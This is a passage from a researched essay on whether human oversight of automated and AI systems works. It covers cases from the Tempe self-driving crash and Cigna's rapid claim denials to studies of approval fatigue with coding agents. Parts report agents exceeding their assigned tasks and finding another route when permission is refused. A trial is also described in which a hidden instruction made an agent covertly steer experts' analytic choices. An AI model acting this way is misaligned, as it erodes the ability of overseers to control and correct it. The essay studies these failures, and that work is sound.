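If an office gives its monitor a second job because she rarely has to intervene, it recreates the conditions in which people did badly. Removing the second job would not fully solve the problem, since Mackworth's watchers had only one task and still got worse at it.

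### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that these limits undermine the usual plan for automating a process, in which a computer runs it and the former operator stays on in case something goes wrong. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Dealing with abnormal conditions is usually one of them.
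2. To notice abnormal conditions, the operator has to watch a process in which little happens. People can't do this for long, so designers add alarms, and then someone has to notice if an alarm stops working.
3. The operator also has to judge whether the computer is deciding correctly. But designers installed the computer because it decides faster than she can and takes more into account, so she can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.
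4. To take over, she needs skills and knowledge that people keep only by using them. After years of watching, an expert may have become a beginner again.
5. She also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. In an emergency there may be no time for that.
6. She takes over when something is wrong, which is when she needs more skill than usual.

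Bainbridge concludes that automation gives the operator a job that only someone actively controlling the process could do. The most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also dismisses the common remedy of making the operator keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The third premise is the weakest when applied to decisions about people. Bainbridge had in mind computers that follow fully specified rules. A caseworker can tell from the bank's letter in the file that a refusal is wrong, without following the model's calculation. But a monitor who watches only daily totals doesn't see the letter, and is in much the same position as the plant operator.

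*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, criticizes the attitude described in the first premise. It argues that engineers treat variation in human performance as a liability when it is also an indispensable asset, since few of their own safety measures would work unless people adapted to circumstances.

### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

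| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian but does not recognise her as one |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and the pedestrian is where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 | The system recognises that a collision is imminent but holds back its brakes |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert |
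| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

Uber had designed the system to wait one second before braking hard. The delay allowed for false alarms and gave the operator time to take control. If a crash was still unavoidable after that second, the system would not brake hard, even to reduce the impact. The operator was therefore the main safeguard, but the alert came far too late for anyone to respond.

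The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The investigators based this estimate on how a driver would react. A monitor also has to decide whether the car has detected the pedestrian and is about to brake, so even an attentive monitor might have needed longer.

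This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Her phone was streaming a video throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cameras in the cars, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, leaving that person to both watch the road and record events on a tablet.

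The NTSB calls such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. One crash isn't enough to establish that, since drivers of ordinary cars also look at their phones. But earlier in the same trip, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight and nothing happened. A driver who did that in an ordinary car would probably have quickly learned not to do it again.

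Emergency braking could have prevented the death even without better monitoring. The car, a Volvo, came with its own braking system, but Uber had disabled it during autonomous driving because the Volvo and Uber radars might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

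### Patriot missiles in Iraq

The crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries in the 2003 Iraq war had to recognise false alarms, whereas the Tempe operator had to notice a danger that the software had failed to recognise. In two incidents, Patriots fired at aircraft from their own side, killing three of the people aboard. The system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radar.

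The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that crews had little to check these labels against. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Links to other radars and command posts were so limited that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The full report is classified, and the public summary gives no figure for how long the crews had to decide.

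The Board also criticised how the crews were meant to work. The system ran largely automatically, and the army had trained operators to trust its software. This design suits a heavy missile attack, when people can't assess each target in time. But in 30 days the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles.

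The crews had little chance to learn this from experience. The Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, which would have given operators good reason to trust the system. But that record doesn't measure how well the system recognised friendly aircraft.

The Board recommended giving operators more control, better identification and better communications. More control would probably have achieved little without the other two, because a crew that can't tell whether a target is friendly has no good basis for a veto. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied".

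### Do people lose skills to AI?

The officers' skills faded because of what they had trained for, not necessarily because of automation. The Polish study *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked more directly at what happens when experts start working with AI. Its subjects were doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four centres introduced software that marks suspected growths, then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

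The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time and there was no comparison centre without AI. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, which rose partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, making room for patients from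 the waiting list. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies. It is harder to rule out that the kind of patients changed.

The results with AI add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had merely lost skill and the software made up for it, detection with AI should have stayed at least as high as before. Budzyń and colleagues read these results differently and suspect that trials have overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in those trials also did worse whenever it was off.

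Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose in a letter that doctors who can rely on AI to find growths turn their attention to other parts of the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say in their reply to this and other letters that their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

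A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
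| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after the AI period differed significantly from those before it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any harm may therefore be temporary.

At least two other explanations could reconcile the studies. First, the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have barely relied on it. Second, the growths the Polish doctors missed may have been mainly small ones, which the Norwegian measure left out. The Polish doctors' detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. The evidence that AI erodes experts' skills over months is therefore weak so far. Neither study can show what happens to people who spend years watching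 a system and never do the task themselves.

### When monitoring can work

For Bainbridge, whether a person can usefully take over depends largely on how quickly a failure develops.

| Situation | Arrangement she recommends |
|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | The system shuts itself down |
| The process can safely run on for several minutes | A person works out what is wrong and shuts it down |
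| There is less time, but enough for a rehearsed response | A person carries out steps practised often on a realistic simulator, and the system does the rest |
| The failure takes a few seconds and gives no warning | The system responds automatically |

If an automatic response is impossible in the last case and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues that nobody should build the process. The Tempe car came close to that case, because its designers relied on a person to act within seconds and gave her no useful warning.

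Bainbridge also wants alarms for any rare event that someone must notice quickly, but not so many that they confuse the operator. Alarms are especially important where automation hides a fault. A controller that keeps correcting for a slow leak will hold the pressure steady until it can no longer compensate, so the operator discovers the leak only once it is out of control. Bainbridge therefore thinks automatic systems should fail obviously.

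Operators could keep up their skills by running the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation without AI, and separate records of doctors' performance with and without it, which would at least reveal a decline. But the doctors in the Polish study did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, and detection in those still fell. If AI caused the decline, regular work without it did not prevent it.

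Failures at the benefits office develop more slowly than those in the car or the missile battery. Suppose a faulty update caused the earlier jump in the office's refusal rate from 6% to 19%, which meant 520 extra refusals a day. If the letters go out overnight, the monitor has hours to act. With an alarm set at 10%, she wouldn't have to watch the figure all day. If she has rehearsed pausing the software and reading a sample of the refused claims, she could probably stop most of the wrong letters.

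The alarm would not help if the update made the software refuse 200 honest claimants a day and pay 200 fraudulent ones it would previously have refused. The refusal rate would stay at 6%, so the day would look normal to the monitor, and someone would have to open the files to find the errors.

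## How does a sign-off become decorative, and how can one tell?

An office can require a caseworker to approve each decision before it takes effect because it wants someone to open every file, but her signature doesn't prove that she read anything. A sign-off is *decorative* if the person approves wrong outputs about as readily as right ones.

### Comparing two approval rates

To apply this test, the office needs to know what share of right outputs the caseworker approves and what share of wrong ones. If she approves 99% of right refusals but only 60% of wrong ones, a refusal with her signature is more likely to be right than one without it. If she approves 99% of right refusals and 98% of wrong ones, her signature is almost no evidence that a refusal is right. Her catch rate is then 2% and her false override rate is 1%. A sign-off is decorative whenever those two rates are about equal.

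The test doesn't measure effort, so a caseworker who studies every refusal for five minutes will still fail it if nothing on her screen distinguishes honest claimants from fraudsters. A caseworker may also pass for some kinds of error and fail for others, for example by catching every mistaken name but no misread bank statement.

European data protection guidance, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), asks for oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", but that phrase does not define anything an office could measure. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's institutions, calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. This is a stricter standard than not being decorative. The caseworker in the earlier example caught 40% of wrong decisions and reversed 2% of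 right ones, so her sign-off was not decorative, but with the better model it failed the stricter standard.

### How approval becomes empty

Automation bias is only part of the explanation. *How Context Matters*, a study of Polish job centres, argues that researchers had focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected the conditions in which staff work. Several of those conditions can make an approval a formality even if the person giving it doesn't particularly trust the machine.

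The simplest reason a sign-off becomes decorative is that the reviewer has too little time. A caseworker who must approve 300 cases in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. At about four words a second, that is enough to read roughly a page, with no time to think about it. If a proper check takes six minutes, she can check 80 files a day and must approve the other 220 unread. Even if she catches every error in the files she checks, she will catch only about 27% of all errors, unless she can tell in advance which files need her attention.

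More time doesn't help a caseworker who has no independent information. Suppose her screen shows the score of 82 and the two facts that raised it, the claimant's recent moves and new bank account. Both facts are true, so checking them won't reveal that the refusal is wrong. For that, she needs the bank's letter and the tenancy agreement. The EDPS recommends that systems display a confidence level and the reasoning behind their outputs. That may help her spot faulty reasoning, but an explanation drawn from the model's own data can't supply a fact missing from that data.

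A preselected default can also settle much of the decision before the caseworker sees it. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by the technology executive Tony Bader, describes managers who approve a result after AI has ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set the default. Bader doesn't measure the effect, but in the greenhouse gas experiment described earlier, people marked fewer figures as wrong when they had to type in a correction. If the benefits office shows the caseworker 50 refusals with every box already ticked, she can approve them all with one click, but has to find and untick any she disagrees with.

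Some organisations penalise only disagreement. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026), a legal study of two Spanish risk tools, describes the choice facing an official who doubts a score. If someone is hurt after she departs from the score, she alone is blamed for ignoring an official calculation, but if she followed it, her superiors treat the harm as a fault in the procedure. In the benefits office, overriding a flag might require a 15-minute written justification, with a reprimand if the claim later proves fraudulent, while nobody traces a wrong refusal back to the person who approved it. Even when the caseworker is certain a flag is wrong, overriding it then brings her extra work and the risk of a reprimand, while approving it brings neither, so she has a reason to agree without being told to.

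Finally, the person may lack the authority to change the result. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. Its external advisory group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Similarly, a caseworker might object to every wrong refusal, but her manager might reinstate them all. Her own record would look excellent, so the office should apply the test to the decisions that take effect.

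These causes often occur together, and removing one may achieve nothing while another remains.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, built a process called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Software checks whether Cigna accepts the test or treatment in a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If it doesn't, a company doctor signs off on the denial. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reporters relied on internal documents and former employees, including a doctor who described signing 50 denials in ten seconds. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

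The workload figures support a similar conclusion without relying on the disputed average. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the process to speed up payment for routine screenings. Cigna also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit over PXDX. It says doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and could approve the denial if they agreed with it.

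Even on that account, the doctors had little information beyond the procedure and the diagnosis, which the software had already compared. From those two items, a doctor might notice that the software had misapplied the policy, but not that something in the patient's records justified the test. ProPublica describes one such patient, Nick van Terheyden, a physician. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read his records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

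One patient's case can't show how often Cigna's doctors approved wrong denials, and the spreadsheet that ProPublica obtained counts only denials, not the cases in which a doctor disagreed with the software. Appeals wouldn't reveal the number either, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

The courts haven't settled the matter. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits but let their claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to seek class certification. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

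### Polish job centres

Poland's job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A counsellor interviewed each person, entered the answers, and could then accept or change the profile the software calculated. About one in three people were assigned the third profile, and most centres offered them almost nothing.

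Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, according to ministry figures cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Just under half of counsellors had ever changed one. To do so, they had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect, and the software reminded them that it recorded every change. They also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and in 2015 more than two-thirds of interviews took four minutes or less. *Poland*, by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, adds that staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

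But the 0.58% rate of changes understates the counsellors' influence, because they could also affect a profile before the software calculated it. The software's question about what made it hard for a person to find work had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness. One counsellor described entering "too much competition" if the problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if it seemed to be personal hygiene. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. This guesswork could as easily make a profile less accurate as more accurate.

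The ministry had promoted the software as an objective replacement for staff's subjective judgement, so by that standard a low rate of changes was a success. Yet in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. The system ended for a different reason, a 2018 Constitutional Court ruling that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data it used.

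### Prisoners and bombing targets

In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as a prisoner reoffending. They enter up to 43 risk factors, the software calculates a risk level, and about a hundred staff known as validators accept or change it. A justice department official told AlgorithmWatch, for its article *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, that the validators' level matched the software's in at least 95% of cases. The official also said the result "guides the decision-making, but does not condition it".

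Frequent agreement with RisCanvi may be reasonable, since a researcher who studied the tool reports that it is about as accurate as human experts, in a 2024 research highlight from ICREA, a Catalan research institution. Martínez Cristóbal concludes that human oversight of RisCanvi fails in practice, but bases this on laws, audits and earlier research rather than on observing validators.

The 95% figure does limit how many wrong ratings the validators can correct. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit published by the Catalan justice department, compared the software's ratings with what prisoners later did. The full version failed to give a high-risk rating to 72% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend violently, and gave one to 10% of those who did not. If 5% of prisoners reoffend, roughly the rate the audit mentions, about 130 of every 1,000 ratings turn out wrong. Validators who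 change 50 of those 1,000 ratings can correct at most 50 of the wrong ones. But the two sets of figures come from different periods, and nobody could have spotted many of the 130 at the time, since people with a low risk sometimes reoffend. The calculation therefore can't show that the validators approve ratings blindly.

A more recent Spanish example has the same weakness. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) found more than 200 court rulings from 2024 that cite a prison risk table from 1993. The table rates foreign prisoners without ties to Spain as high-risk even if they have no other risk factors. The rulings show that the judges saw the score, but a judge who cites a score may also have weighed it against other evidence.

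In April 2024 the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza as targets. Intelligence officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman marked by mistake but not a male civilian, so if the officers' account is right, the approval was decorative for most errors.

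The army denied this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. We can't tell from this rule how long analysts spent on each examination, or from the officers' recollections how many wrong targets they approved.

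### Why a low override rate proves little

The EDPS cites Durham police in England, who began using a tool called HART in 2017 to assess whether suspects would reoffend. Officers often followed its recommendations, and the EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias. But officers who checked every recommendation carefully would also often agree with a good tool.

Consider 10,000 outputs, of which 99% are right, and three reviewers who can each approve or reverse them.

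| | Perfect reviewer | Reverses 1% at random | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| Wrong after review | 0 | 198 | 100 |
| Share of right outputs approved | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 0% | 99% | 100% |

The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same override rate. They differ in every other row, but filling in any of those rows requires knowing which outputs were wrong. The random reviewer does more harm than the one who approves everything. A manager who requires staff to override at least 1% of outputs, to prove they are paying attention, may get random overrides.

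An override rate is more informative if the office also knows how often the model is wrong. Each override corrects at most one error, so the share of errors that reviewers correct cannexceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If the Polish software gave 10% of people the wrong profile, counsellors who changed 0.58% of profiles corrected at most 6% of the errors. If it was wrong for only 0.5% of people, they could have corrected every error.

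### What does reveal an empty approval

The most direct method is to put known errors in the queue. The benefits office could take 50 old claims that investigators have confirmed as honest, attach a refusal to each, and add one a day to the caseworker's 300 cases. If she approves 49 of the 50 refusals, and approves 99% of her ordinary cases, her sign-off is decorative for errors of that kind. Ten planted claims would be too few, because a caseworker who catches a quarter of all errors has about a 6% chance of missing all ten.

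The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones. If the office plants refusals with the wrong name, it will learn only whether the caseworker checks names. The errors also have to be rare, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, and a caseworker who sees a planted one every ten minutes will look more vigilant than she normally is. Someone must also stop any planted refusal she approves before it reaches a real claimant.

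Planting errors requires cases with a known answer, which the Polish job centres may not have had, because nobody can look up an unemployed person's correct profile. An office can instead use blind second decisions, in which a colleague decides a sample of the same files without seeing the model's output or the first caseworker's decision. Suppose the colleague decides 1,000 claims and disagrees with the model on 50. If the first caseworker approved the model's output in 98% of the claims where the colleague agreed with it and 96% of the claims where he disagreed, she was probably not responding to anything in the files. If she approved only half of the 50, she evidently saw some of the same problems he did.

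The colleague will sometimes be wrong, so a third person should examine the disagreements before anyone calls them errors. He may also make some of the same mistakes as the model, which the comparison would not reveal. At six minutes a file, the exercise takes about 100 hours, so an office can do it occasionally but not every week.

Measuring review time takes much less work, because the software usually records when someone opens and closes a case. The average alone can mislead, since an experienced caseworker may need only twenty seconds for a simple claim. Comparing time with case difficulty is more useful. Someone who reads the files will spend longer on forty pages of contradictory documents than on two pages that agree. A reviewer who spends nine seconds on each is almost certainly not reading the longer one. Longer times on harder files are weaker evidence that her review is more than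 decorative, because she may read everything and still defer to the flag, as the radiologists and teachers in the earlier experiments often did.

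## Can people oversee AI agents that do most of the work?

An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out long tasks by running programs and editing files, with little human help. Suppose the manager of the benefits office asks one to find out whether the fraud model saves money. The agent reads 10,000 old claims, writes a program to analyse them, and an hour later delivers a four-page report that recommends keeping the model.

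Along the way, the agent asked her 60 times for permission to run a command. But it didn't ask her before choosing to compare this year's payments with last year's, though it could equally well have compared them with payments at offices without such a model. That choice may already have settled the recommendation. She has the final say on the report, but most of what she knows about the work comes from the agent's summary.

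### Hundreds of small approvals

Most of the evidence comes from programming. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of what agents do through Anthropic's public API, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every command and file change, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 93% of the prompts, according to an Anthropic figure quoted in the guide *Claude Code auto mode*. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

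Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users have either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off, so nobody approves individual steps in those sessions.

Reading the prompts more carefully would not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Prompts typically show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. All 290 reports describe failures, so they can't show how often approval fails.

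Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Several also described agents that did more than they were asked, while staying inside the folders the practitioners had opened to them. Permissions limit where an agent can act, but a permitted action can still have nothing to do with the task. Refusing permission may not stop an agent either, because agents look for another way to reach the goal.

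Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which software decides which actions to allow. It was introduced in March 2026 and is now the default on several plans. Anthropic says internal and third-party research suggests that auto mode is safer than the way a typical user handles prompts. But the company is assessing its own product, and people who click through prompts are a low standard, so the result doesn't show how auto mode compares with someone who is paying attention.

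### Checking work that looks finished

A person can also let the agent finish and then check its work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well this works with 36 people who knew at least the basics of the programming language Python. Each participant did six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers had arranged for the agent's code to contain a silent defect, an error that the supplied automatic tests did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

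Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they had not fixed the defect as when they had.

Few of them had simply trusted the tests, but many participants checked something other than what was wrong. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not expose this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

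| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the two remaining defects without a targeted check of this kind.

The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The share fixed rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen the results of their earlier solutions. One participant said that seeing these results made him suspect a trap. Programmers at work seldom find out so soon when their code is wrong.

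An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its tests, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. The overall result also depends on which errors the researchers planted, since the share fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks.

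*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a smaller study, found a similar trade-off in data science. Twenty professionals used an agent to work on a hiring test from a large American company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less of the test as a result.

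### More code than people can review

At most software companies, a colleague also reviews each proposed change, called a *pull request*, before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this second check at a company that set out to double its output with AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

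The company set its target in June 2025. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
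| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages don't reflect the growth in volume. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. If volume grew 3.1-fold, about 99 of 310 had none. The number with a written comment still rose, from 39 to about 65. Reviewers were therefore doing more work, but far more code was going into the product without a colleague having looked at it.

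The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers who approved without comment may still have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that such measures miss many defects. Developers don't reverse a change if nobody has noticed the problem. The human reviews that disappeared may also have caught little, in which case losing them did little harm. We can't tell from the study, because it doesn't measure how many errors either the human or the automated reviewers caught.

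The figures come from a single company that gave its staff unlimited AI tools, and several things changed there at once. They show that human review failed to keep up, but other companies might respond by hiring more reviewers or producing less code.

### Fifty analysts and a coin

Defects and bugs are errors that someone could find, but an agent also makes choices that have more than one reasonable answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial published by Anthropic in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts make those choices themselves.

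They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of data to estimate what effect something has had. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code analysing an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board would expand the programme if it raised farms' productivity by about 3% to 4%, and otherwise close it. But the board had not defined productivity, so the analyst had to make four choices before reaching a recommendation:

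| Question | Options |
|---|---|
| What counts as productivity? | Crop per hectare, or crop per unit of operating cost |
| How should one compare farms? | By how much each group changed over time, or by adjusting for differences between the groups |
| Which farms matter? | Those that enrolled, or all members |
| How much should each farm count? | Equally, or in proportion to its production |

Both options were defensible each time, and four such choices allow 16 different analyses. According to *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, each choice could shift the estimate by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold.

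For each choice, and for the recommendation itself, the equivalent of a coin flip decided which side the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that side. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), it had to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts knew or guessed that the agent had these instructions.

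The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time on the four analytical choices. A coin flip decided which side the agent took, so they would have matched it about 50% of the time even if it had no influence. A better measure of its influence is that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, its position determined about 72% of the choices, and the other 28% would have been the same either way.

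Among analysts who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent contradicted them, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. But on 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and on 39% the analyst neither took one nor asked about alternatives. More experience, more education and less trust in AI did not reliably protect people, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

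The agent had a much weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured an option, analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend it, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). By then, however, the earlier choices had largely determined the estimate. The four coin flips for those choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or close the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 72-point effect. It suggests that an analyst could resist the agent's final recommendation and still reach a conclusion that the agent had shaped.

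Afterwards, 77% of the analysts justified their choices with at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and they weren't necessarily hiding the agent's role, because someone convinced by an argument can honestly repeat it without saying where it came from. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, which may have been partly fair because the agent's last piece of advice had little effect on them.

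The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing a method after seeing which one gives the result they want. Late registration is unlikely to explain a 72-point effect, and the researchers also reported that the effect on the recommendation was not statistically significant.

The hidden instructions matter more when applying the trial's results to everyday work. An ordinary agent might present both options, and people might then follow it less. However, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of test runs without instructions, so it leaned towards certain options anyway. The trial doesn't show how strongly it would have argued for them. The analysts were also new to farming and worked with invented data, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis.

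The agent seems to have helped with the parts of the job that had right and wrong answers. IT之家 reports serious errors of method or coding in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it, or about three of 50 analysts and six of 11. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. The comparison was not randomized. According to 新智元, the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill. Still, a manager who looked only for mistakes would have had good reason to prefer the work done with the agent.

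### Is it a mistake to follow defensible advice?

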